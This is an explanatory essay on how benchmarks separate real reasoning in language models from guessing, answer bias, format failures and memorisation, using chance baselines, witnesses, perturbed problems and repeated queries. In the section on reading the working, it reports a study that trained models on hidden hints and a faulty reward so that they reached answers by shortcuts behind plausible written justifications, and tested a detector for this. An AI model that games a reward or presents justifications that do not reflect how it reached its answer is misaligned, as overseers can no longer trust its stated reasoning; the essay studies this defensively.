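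The score doesn't show that the model was unable to detect cycles. With four worked examples in the prompt, it scored 80% on the easy questions, 70% on the medium ones and 61% on the hard ones. Another OpenAI model of the time, code-davinci-002, scored 50.00% on medium questions and 49.75% on hard ones with worked examples, but 66.83% and 69.00% when the examples also showed the steps. The examples may have taught the models something, or may only have stopped them from habitually giving one answer. Either way, the chance-level scores depended on the prompt as well as the model.

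### Mistakes that average out

In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026), six models read three short exam answers about happiness and matched them to their authors: a male student aged 17, a woman of 28 and a man of 45. Random matching gets none right a third of the time, one right half the time and all three right a sixth of the time, which over 42 sessions averages 14, 21 and 7 sessions. Grok 4.5's counts were 14, 20 and 8, almost exactly what guessing would produce.

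Grok's choices were less even than its scores. It attributed the 17-year-old's answer to the woman 22 times, to the older man 12 times and to the 17-year-old only 8 times. Uniform guessing would average 14 each and produce a split this uneven only about 2% of the time. The 17-year-old wrote formally and cautiously, and several models seem to have taken that as a sign of age. Lee describes Grok's result as equivalent to guessing on this task, but does not treat it as evidence that Grok guesses uniformly at random.

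The older GPT-4o matched 25% of the answers correctly, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. Its average was not clearly below chance, but it got all three answers wrong in 24 of 42 sessions, compared with the 14 expected from guessing. Because it used only three texts, the study provides little evidence about how well models judge age in general.

### Searches that end in NO

GraphNIAH, the benchmark on citation chains, shows more clearly how a model can score at chance without guessing. The depth of a yes/no question is the number of papers in the chain. Tran and Saparov found that at depths 16 and 32, two GPT-5.6 models and three Qwen3.5 models did no better than random guessing, mostly because they answered NO. Of the 415 answers the five models gave at these depths, only six were YES, and all six were correct.

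On a separate set of 100 questions of mixed depths, GPT-5.6 Luna, the smaller of the two GPT models, got 66% right and Qwen3.5-35B got 64%. The table shows how many of the existing chains each model recognised.

| Depth | Questions with a chain | Luna answered YES | Qwen3.5-35B answered YES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13 | 13 | 12 |
| 8 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 16 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| 32 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 50 | 16 | 14 |

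Both models answered NO to all 50 questions that had no chain, so every YES was right. If Luna had assigned its 16 YES answers at random among the 100 questions, the probability of all 16 being right would be about 1 in 270,000.

We would expect these results if Luna answered YES when it found a chain and NO when it didn't. Such a model gets every NO-question right, plus the fraction f of YES-questions whose chains it finds. On a balanced test, its accuracy is ½ + f/2 and its chance-corrected score is f. Luna's 66% accuracy gives a score of 0.32, which would mean it found 32% of the chains. When the chains are too long for it to find any, f is 0 and accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing.

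Luna did better on multiple-choice questions. Tran and Saparov suspected that this was because one of the four papers could always be reached, so the model never had to conclude that no chain existed. To test this, they added a fifth option, that none of the papers could be reached, to the same 100 questions. This option was never correct. Luna's score fell from 68% to 14% and Qwen3.5-35B's from 72% to 15%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed at 97%.

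With five options, the chance level is 20%. Luna scored 14%, but luck could explain the difference. However, Luna chose "none" 85 times and was right on 14 of the other 15 questions, where guessing among the four papers would get about 4 right. It also wrote an average of 306 tokens (pieces of words) instead of 639.

Tran and Saparov conclude that the weaker models stop searching earlier once a negative answer is available. The original four-option results fit this explanation. Luna had correctly answered 54 (63%) of the 86 questions that it got wrong after the change, compared with 25% expected from guessing, so it could extract useful information from the text when it had to choose a paper. Tran and Saparov point out that a model could also guess from how closely related two papers appear, so some of that information may not have come from following citations.

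Luna got none of 100 counting questions right. A random guesser would also get none right about half the time, because chance is only 0.66% per question. But 98 of Luna's answers were too low, and its median answer was 30% of the true number, which again suggests that it stopped partway.

Stopping early doesn't explain every model's mistakes. At depth 32, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash both got 29 of 43 yes/no questions right. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised 7 of the 21 chains and answered NO to all 22 questions without a chain. Gemini 3.8 Flash recognised all 21 chains but also reported a chain in 14 of the 22 questions that had none.

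With only 40 yes/no questions at depth 16 and 43 at depth 32, a score of 50% is compatible with a true accuracy of roughly 35% to 65%. Most of the tests also used low reasoning effort, a setting that limits how much a model writes before answering. At high effort, Luna wrote eight times as much, and its score on 100 questions of all three types rose from 38% to 48%. It also still got right every question it had answered correctly at low effort. Qwen3.5-35B scored 40% at both settings, but it wrote only slightly more at high effort, so this result doesn't show whether a longer search would have helped.

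### The competence floor

Splitting Luna's accuracy between YES-questions and NO-questions makes its tendency to answer NO obvious. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) turned this split into a metric in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*. Their 14,320 prompts are yes/no questions about words such as "probably", "might" and "must". For example, if Savir must be at the party, it follows that he is probably there, but if he only might be there, it doesn't follow that he probably is.

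The competence floor is a model's accuracy on questions whose right answer is "yes" or on questions whose right answer is "no", whichever is lower. The very small Qwen3-0.6B scored 54.8% overall, slightly above chance, but its floor was 9.5% because it nearly always answered "yes". Only 9 of the 29 models had a floor above 50%. Google's Gemma 4 31B had the highest, at 67.5%, followed by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 64.2%.

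Hasan and colleagues treat 0.5 as the random baseline and conclude that only 9 of 29 models exceed chance. But 0.5 is the expected floor only for a coin-flipper. Suppose a blind answerer says "yes" with probability q. It gets a share q of the yes-questions right and a share 1 − q of the no-questions, so its expected floor on a long test is

min(q, 1 − q),

which is never more than 0.5. Its balanced accuracy is (q + 1 − q)/2, or 0.5 whatever q is. A floor clearly above 0.5 therefore rules out every blind strategy, but a floor below 0.5 doesn't show that a model is at chance.

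| Answerer | Accuracy on yes-questions | Accuracy on no-questions | Balanced accuracy | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Always "yes" | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0.00 |
| Blind, "yes" 75% of the time | 75% | 25% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Hypothetical model | 95% | 45% | 70% | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, on this benchmark | 45.5% | 79.9% | 62.7% | 0.455 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, on GraphNIAH | 32% | 100% | 66% | 0.32 |

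The hypothetical model has a balanced accuracy of 70%, but its floor, the lower of its two class accuracies, is 0.45 and fails the 0.5 threshold. On a balanced test, it would answer "yes" 75% of the time. A blind answerer with the same habit would have a floor of 0.25, so the model is 0.20 above its own baseline. Its balanced accuracy is also 0.20 above 0.5. The two gaps match because the floor always equals the balanced accuracy minus half the difference between the two class accuracies, and that difference is the same for the model and the blind answerer. A low floor can therefore result from poor ability to tell yes-questions from no-questions, a strong lean towards one answer, or both.

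The same results look better under balanced accuracy. Calculated from the accuracies that Hasan and colleagues publish, it is above 50% for 23 of the 29 models, although five of those are less than 2 points above. Most of the models therefore use some information in the questions. The floor is still useful for finding models that are unreliable on one of the two answers, a weakness that overall accuracy can hide.

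The answer key also lowers some floors. Given that Savir might be at the party, a model may be asked whether it is false that he will probably be there. The answer key counts "yes" as correct, but "no" is defensible because the premise leaves open how likely he is to come. All nine models with a floor above 0.5 scored below 50% on negated questions about inferences that don't hold. Asking whether it is *invalid to conclude* that he will probably be there avoids the problem. Gemma 4 31B scored 100% (rounded) on the questions worded with "valid" or "invalid", but 85% on those worded with "true" or "false".

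Hasan and colleagues also calculated the floor from the questions without negation, which avoids this problem. Ten models exceeded 0.5 on that version, including GPT-5.4-mini, with a floor of 0.671. The two versions were strongly correlated (0.90). Qwen3-0.6B did even worse on the version without negation, with a floor of 0.030.

### What a score below chance implies

On a balanced yes/no test, any blind strategy that answers every question has an expected score of 50%. If a model answers every question and scores below 50% by more than luck would explain, its answers must depend on the questions. Those answers carry information about the correct ones, because reversing them would turn a score of 30% into 70%.

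With more options, a low score is less informative. If a model has accuracy a on questions with n options, replacing each of its answers with a random choice among the others gives an expected accuracy of

(1 − a)/(n − 1).

A model that scores 10% on four-option questions would rise only to 30%, because knowing that one option is probably wrong leaves three others.

A misleading cue can produce a score below chance. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) compared the probabilities that 35 language models assigned to paired sentences differing in one word. In one pair, a car gets a parking ticket from an explorer, which is unlikely, or from a brake, which is impossible. The possible sentence should be more probable, and random choice would favour it half the time. But "brake", unlike "explorer", is related to cars. On the 154 English pairs in which relatedness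 favoured the impossible sentence, every model scored at or below chance.

The larger models often did worse than the smaller ones. When the possible sentence described a typical event with a related word, such as a doctor discovering a cure, the models did much better. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that language models may rely on typical events and related words instead of knowledge of what is possible. The models didn't have to answer a question, so a preference for "yes" or a misread answer can't explain the results. For the same reason, the results don't show how the models would answer if asked whether a brake can issue a ticket.

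A model can also score below chance because it interprets a question differently from the person who wrote the answer key. Hasan and colleagues wrote some negated questions with a prefix ("Is it incorrect that…?") and others with a separate "not" ("Is it not correct that…?"). The expected answers were the same, but Sonnet 4.6 scored 78.5% on the first wording and 17.5% on the second. The expected answer is "no" for 11 of the benchmark's 15 question templates when they are negated, so always answering "yes" would score about 27%. Sonnet's 17.5% is lower than that, so its answers must have depended on the questions.

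In everyday English, "Is it not correct that…?" usually invites agreement, and "yes" means that the statement is correct. Read that way, Sonnet's answers score 82.5%, slightly higher than with the prefix. This suggests that Sonnet drew most of the inferences correctly and took the question as many people would. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge the ambiguity but suggest instead that it confuses models.

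All 29 models averaged 29.2% on "Does it not follow that…?". This is below the 50% expected from a coin flip but close to the 27% that always answering "yes" would score, so by itself it is weaker evidence of reversed answers than Sonnet's score.

The way a score is measured can also push it slightly below chance. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) compared the probabilities that small models gave to correct and false completions. When the false completions followed one consistent rule, the models gave the correct completion the higher probability in slightly less than half of the pairs (47.0% in one case). An earlier draft attributed this to the simplicity of the false rules. The researchers later found that the false completions were 0.58 tokens shorter on average, which tends to raise a text's total probability. When they compared only completions of equal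 length, the four scores ranged from 46.7% to 49.3%, and they drew no conclusion from the remaining shortfall.

A baseline can be the problem as well, as with the very wide random ranges that outscored most models at predicting algorithm performance.

### Answers lost to the format

On a test with two possible answers, a score far below 50% may only mean that many responses didn't count as answers. DeepSeek-R1 7B scored 20.2% on the benchmark of Hasan and colleagues, but 61.5% of its responses were neither a clear "yes" nor a clear "no", and these counted as wrong. If a share r of responses is unusable and the rest are guesses with chance level c, the expected score is

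(1 − r) × c.

For DeepSeek, this is 0.385 × 0.5, or 19.3%, close to its actual score. It was right on about 52% of the questions it answered.

The missing answers also made the model look sensitive to names. It gave no clear answer to 46% of questions with Indian names and 87% of those with Japanese names, so its overall accuracy differed by about 21 points between groups of names. Its accuracy on the questions it answered varied by only about 6 points.

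Qwen3-4B had a similar problem. Up to 96% of its responses broke the required format until Hasan and colleagues restricted its output to "yes" or "no". With 96% of responses unusable, it could not have scored more than 4%, however good its reasoning was. With the restriction, it scored 56.9%. Gemini 3.8 Flash also lost points to formatting on GraphNIAH's counting questions. It got 55 of 100 right, and 18 of its 45 failed responses had no number in the required place.

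Hasan and colleagues classified each response by its first answer token and turned off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could. Their scores therefore measure how well models answer immediately, and a low score doesn't show that the same model would fail if it could work through the question first.

Changing the form of a question can change the answer even when every response is readable. Braun (2025) found in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* that rephrasing questions as yes/no questions significantly changed models' answers in English, German and Polish. According to Hasan and colleagues, Braun's models leaned towards "no" in English, whereas people tend to agree. When Hasan and colleagues asked models whether two probable events are probably both true, 13 models leaned towards "yes" and 16 towards "no".

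Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem with default letters. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (*The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance*, 2024) found that models assign different underlying probabilities to the option letters on MMLU, which affect scores much as a rule of guessing A when unsure would. Suppose a model knows 40% of the answers on a balanced four-option test and answers A to everything else. It scores 55%, the same as if it spread its guesses evenly, but it gets every question right when the answer is A and only 40% of the others. Moore and colleagues propose a variant of MMLU meant to separate such test-taking habits from performance on the task.

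The format can also make a task easier. In Lee's study, Claude Fable 5 matched the 17-year-old's answer to the right person in 33 of 36 sessions when it could choose among the three people. When it had to estimate the age without options, it was correct in only 26% of sessions. An estimate counted as correct if it was a range that included 17 or a single age within three years of it. Grok 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4 never estimated the age correctly, but they had matched the answer to the right person in 4 to 8 of 42 sessions. When matching, a model can use the other two texts and rule out the other two ages, so it can succeed without being able to estimate a writer's age from one text.

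## Tests that come closer to reasoning

A score above chance can come from a habit, a shortcut or memorized answers, and a better random baseline won't always reveal which. Researchers learn more by changing the test. They can ask for evidence along with the answer, alter a problem in ways that shouldn't affect how to solve it, ask the same question more than once, or read the steps the model writes out.

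### Asking for evidence

A witness is evidence that a program can check to confirm an answer. If a model says that two nodes in a graph are connected, a path between them is a witness. Requiring a witness leaves the question and the right answer unchanged, but a lucky "yes" no longer earns credit.

Dai, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Graph Reasoning Ability of Large Language Models*, asked models to write out a path whenever they said one existed. They scored the verdict alone, then the verdict and path together. In one test, GPT-4 received parts of a network of related English words, with ID codes in place of the words and the one-way links written as a list. The table covers pairs that had a path between them.

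| Links between the two words | Right verdict | Right verdict and valid path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 64.0% |
| 2 | 100% | 64.9% |
| 3 | 98.1% | 48.1% |
| 4 | 78.1% | 12.2% |
| More than 5 | 65.4% | 0% |

For the most distant pairs, GPT-4 gave the right verdict 65.4% of the time but never a valid path. A tendency to answer "connected" would explain this. When the only path ran in the opposite direction, making "no path" the right answer, GPT-4 was right 17.5% of the time. It therefore answered "connected" more often for these pairs than for the distant pairs that were connected, although the reverse paths may have caused these errors.

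GPT-4 did better on artificial graphs with two-way edges. In the largest of these, it answered "connected" for 98% of the pairs that were five edges apart and gave a valid path for 76%. A random sequence of nodes would rarely contain five or more real edges in a row, so most of these paths can't be lucky guesses.

GraphNIAH required no witness for "no path" verdicts, so a model could still earn credit for them by luck or by giving up early. A list of every node reachable from the start would serve as a witness, because a program can check that no edge leads out of the list and that the goal isn't on it. If GraphNIAH required such a list, GPT-5.6 Luna couldn't earn credit by stopping early and answering NO.

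### Finding the error in a proof

One task in ProofGrid, the benchmark in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026), has 300 short logic proofs, half of them correct. A model earns a point for accepting a correct proof. To earn a point on an incorrect proof, it must reject the proof and identify the first error's line and kind (syntax, type or logic). Arkoudas and Batzoglou compare this full task with a version that counts only the yes/no verdict, which they label "Guessing Only".

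| Model or strategy | Full task | Verdict only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 97% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92% | 95% |
| o3 | 82% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 (405B) | 60% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | 46% |
| Coin flip, naming a random error | about 25% | 50% |
| Always "correct" | 50% | 50% |

GPT-4o's verdicts were right 51% of the time, about what random guessing would score when half the proofs are correct. Its score of 23% on the full task was also close to what coin flips would get. But GPT-4o was not guessing at random, since more than half of its mistakes on the full task were rejections of correct proofs.

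DeepSeek-V3 also rejected nearly all the proofs (291 of 300), so its verdict score is not very informative. Its full-task score of 23% is more useful. That score is about 69 points, of which at most 9 can have come from accepting proofs, so DeepSeek-V3 must have identified the first error in about 60 of the 150 incorrect proofs. The proofs average 31 steps, so picking a step at random would find only a few of these errors. DeepSeek-V3 could often find real errors, but it also reported errors in correct proofs.

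In the full task, a model can still score by luck on the other half of the test, because accepting a proof requires no evidence. Llama accepted 84% of the proofs, which earned it at least 130 of its roughly 180 points. Reporting the score on incorrect proofs separately would avoid this problem.

The difference between the two columns reflects more than guessing, because a model also loses the point if it finds a real error that isn't the first one, or finds the first error but misclassifies it. Newer systems still have trouble locating the first error. The proof-checking system in *FaithSieve* (2026), running on GPT-5.4, gave the right verdict on 185 of 200 university-level proofs. It rejected 64 of the 70 incorrect proofs but located the first error in only 48.

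A model is even less likely to write a whole valid proof by luck. On MATH-500, which checks only final answers, GPT-4.1 scored 87.6%, DeepSeek 3.1 scored 91.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 91%. On ProofGrid, where they had to write logic proofs, they scored 35%, 49% and 94%. ProofGrid also required them to learn an unfamiliar proof language from the prompt, so the first two models' lower scores don't show that they guessed on MATH-500. A proof that passes the checker is valid, but the model may have adapted it from a similar proof in its training data.

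### Changing the problem but not the solution

If a model solves a problem by a method that works in general, irrelevant changes to the problem shouldn't affect its answer. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) tested this with 38 models and 60 graduate-level economics problems. Each problem had a second version with a red herring, a passage that looks relevant but doesn't change the solution or the answer. The red herrings were typically 37 words long. Each model answered each version ten times and was asked to explain its answer in five of them.

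The models got 58.7% of the original versions right. Adding the red herring lowered their accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, about a fifth of its original level. Accuracy fell for 37 of the 38 models, and the exception, Claude Sonnet 4, improved by 0.2 points. Models that reason at length by default lost 11.4 points and models without a reasoning mode lost 13.9, but this difference is small enough to be due to chance.

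A blind guesser would score the same on both versions, so the drop is evidence that the models were not simply guessing. They were using the text, including a part they should have ignored. But whatever method they used on the original versions didn't reliably work on the changed ones.

The absence of a drop would be harder to interpret. A model can't do worse on a problem it never solves, so a weak model can look robust just because its score has little room to fall. When Akimitsu excluded the cases in which a model had failed all ten attempts at the original version, the drop rose from 12.6 points (on a slightly smaller sample) to 17.1.

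The experiment has only two versions of each problem, so it can't separate the effect of a misleading passage from the effect of extra text. Adding a third version with obviously irrelevant filler could separate them. A red herring doesn't change the right answer, so it also wouldn't expose a model that had memorised the answers. Akimitsu kept the problems private to prevent memorisation.

Changing the numbers in a problem tests for memorised answers more directly. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLMs’ Mathematical Reasoning with Unseen Random Variables Questions*, wrote programs that generate new versions of 230 problems by drawing new numbers and calculating the new answers. Half the problems come from MATH and half from programming exercises rewritten as mathematics. Each model answered the original and five new versions. These are the results for the MATH problems, from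 models that are now outdated:

| Model | Original versions | New versions | All five new versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 92.5% | 85.2% |
| o3-mini | 97.4% | 92.5% | 82.6% |
| GPT-4o | 83.5% | 76.7% | 57.4% |
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 57.4% | 46.4% | 25.2% |

DeepSeek-R1 solved every original problem but missed 43 of the 575 new versions. If it had been equally likely to fail on any of them, it would have solved all five new versions for about 68% of the problems. It did so for 85.2%, so its mistakes were concentrated on a few problems. For seven problems, it solved at most one of the five new versions, and those seven account for at least 28 of the 43 mistakes.

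DeepSeek-R1 may have memorised the answers to these seven problems. o3-mini and GPT-4o also had exactly seven such problems each. If they were the same seven, a fault in the new versions or their answer key would be at least as likely an explanation as memorisation. Hong and colleagues tried to keep the new versions as difficult as the originals, and found no significant increase in calculation errors.

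Changing the numbers in a problem prevents a model from relying on a memorised answer, but the model could still use a fixed series of steps it learned for that type of problem. It might then fail when a red herring makes the problem look like a different type, so changing numbers and adding red herrings test for different weaknesses.

### Asking more than once

A guesser who is right with probability c on one attempt gets two independent attempts right with probability c × c, and r independent attempts right with probability

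c^r.

On a four-option question, the chance of guessing right four times in a row is 0.25^4, or about 0.4%. Requiring success on every attempt therefore lowers the chance score as the number of attempts grows, whereas pass@k raises it.

The calculation assumes that guesses are independent, but models often give the same answer repeatedly. The table shows how four answerers would do on balanced yes/no questions. The last column assumes that each question has four variants, two with the answer "yes" and two with "no", and that all four must be right for the question to count as correct.

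| Answerer | One answer | Same question four times | Four variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| New coin flip every time | 50% | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| One coin flip per wording, then repeated | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Always "yes" | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Shortcut that works on every variant | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Asking a model the same question several times removes only the luck that varies between attempts. Asking variants of the question also exposes a model that always gives the same answer, provided that the right answer changes between variants. Neither method detects a shortcut that works on all the variants. To detect one, researchers need questions on which the shortcut fails, such as NLGraph's chains and cliques.

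*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) combines repeats and variants in a benchmark of 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four, each with an original and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

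The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a group, they averaged 85.8%, with a high of 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. When one success was enough, all five scored 100%, which suggests they had the necessary abilities but didn't always use them successfully.

Some drop is inevitable when a test requires several right answers in a row. A model that is right 97% of the time and makes its mistakes independently would get five answers in a row right 86% of the time. Occasional slips could produce a drop of this size without any deeper inconsistency.

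The questions are also not a typical sample of easy tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Visual perception tasks accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so many of the failures are evidence about the models' visual perception rather than their reasoning.

Models can be consistently wrong, so consistency isn't evidence of correctness. In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of 100 commonsense questions designed as traps, all eight models got three questions wrong in every run. In Akimitsu's experiment, the red herring made models less accurate but hardly affected how often they repeated an answer. Models without a reasoning mode became slightly more consistent. However, Akimitsu set the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most probable continuation, so repeated answers were likely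 to be similar anyway.

Researchers can also compare a model's answers across different tasks. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models often wrote proofs containing a faulty step but rejected the same step when asked about it separately. Asking for the same proof again might not have revealed this inconsistency, because the models could have repeated the mistake.

### Reading the working

Evaluators can keep the same questions and final answers but count a correct answer as a success only if the model's written steps are sound. The steps can reveal that a model reached the right answer by invalid reasoning, as Pythia-12B did on nine of the ten correct answers that Yona and colleagues read.

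Akimitsu had another language model compare each explanation with a worked solution. On the original versions, when the prompt asked for an explanation, 62.2% of the answers were correct but only 57.9% of the explanations matched. So at least 7% of the correct answers came with reasoning that didn't match. Some of that reasoning may have been a valid alternative method, so these answers weren't necessarily all lucky.

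Asking for an explanation also raised accuracy by about 6 points, both with and without the red herring. This suggests that writing out the steps sometimes helps a model find the answer, but it doesn't show that the steps produced the answer in any particular case.

On one ProofGrid problem, GPT-4.1 rejected a correct proof and then had to describe the error. It considered several possible errors, dismissed each one and concluded that the proof was correct. Its verdict remained unchanged, presumably because it had given the verdict before writing the description.

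Such cases are harder to detect when the written steps support the answer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, created some deliberately with two small Qwen models. In one experiment, they tested the models on each prompt with and without a hint that gave the correct answer as a Stanford professor's opinion. If a model was right with the hint and wrong without it, they classified its reasoning as a shortcut, however plausible the written steps looked. In other experiments, they trained models on data that contained hidden hints, or with a scoring program that wrongly rewarded certain answers.

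Zhang and colleagues then looked for signs of these shortcuts inside the models. After each written step, they measured how concentrated the model's probabilities were on one final answer. When a model had used a shortcut, the probabilities tended to concentrate on one answer early, before the model wrote the remaining steps. Otherwise, they usually did so more gradually.

On mathematics problems with the professor hint, this measure separated shortcuts from other reasoning with an AUROC of 0.78 for the smaller model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On programming problems with the same kind of hint, the AUROC was 0.64. The AUROC was higher for shortcuts that models had learned in training. In most of the experiments, the measure detected shortcuts better than GPT-4o did by reading the written steps.

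Early confidence can raise suspicion about an answer even when the written steps contain no visible mistake. It doesn't prove that the model took a shortcut, since the problem might just be easy. Measuring it also requires access to the model's probabilities, which companies don't always provide.

### Whether robust success is enough

Researchers disagree about what a model would have to do to show that it reasons. Some think that reasoning amounts to success across varied tests. Hong and colleagues, for example, say that models that do well on both the original problems and the new versions have "genuine mathematical reasoning capabilities". Others think that how a model reaches its answers also matters. For Zhang and colleagues, a model that picks an answer by a shortcut and then writes a justification has bypassed reasoning, even if the answer is right and the justification is convincing.

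One argument for judging reasoning by behaviour is that people usually judge each other's reasoning this way. A teacher, for example, checks whether a student understands a method by setting a new problem. Another argument is that researchers need behaviour to interpret what they find inside a model. Zhang and colleagues could link early confidence to shortcuts only because they had first identified the shortcuts by removing the hint and checking whether the model still answered correctly.

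The main argument for examining how a model reaches its answers is that any set of tests is limited, and different methods can give the same answers on all of them. The small transformer that Abbe and colleagues trained scored well on random graphs and failed only when they tested it on cycles. Someone who understood its method could have predicted that failure without running the test.

In an extreme version of the argument, a machine stores the right answer to every question anyone will ask, so it passes every test without working anything out. Defenders of the behavioural view can reply that no real machine could do this for problems with random numbers. A problem with four numbers, each between 1 and 1,000, has a trillion versions, so a model that reliably solves randomly chosen ones must be calculating something. But its success doesn't show which calculation it uses, or whether that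 calculation would still work if the problem changed in some other way.

The two sides can often agree on what to do next. If two methods would give different answers to some question, researchers can ask the model that question. The disagreement matters most when nobody has thought of such a question yet, which is also when evidence about how the model reaches its answers is most useful. If two methods would give the same answers in every possible case, no behavioural test could tell them apart, and whether only one counts as reasoning depends on how reasoning is defined.

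The working definition used here, reaching an answer by steps that would also work on new cases, draws on both views. It therefore counts a shortcut as reasoning if the shortcut carries over to new cases. Arkoudas and Batzoglou give the example of a model asked whether two colours are enough to colour a graph so that no edge joins two nodes of the same colour. The model can answer "no" at once if it notices a cycle with an odd number of edges and knows the theorem that no graph with such a cycle can be coloured this way. This method works on every graph, and the cycle is proof that anyone can check. Arkoudas and Batzoglou don't object to such shortcuts in practice, but they designed ProofGrid to limit them because they wanted to measure reasoning that depends as little as possible on a model's prior knowledge.
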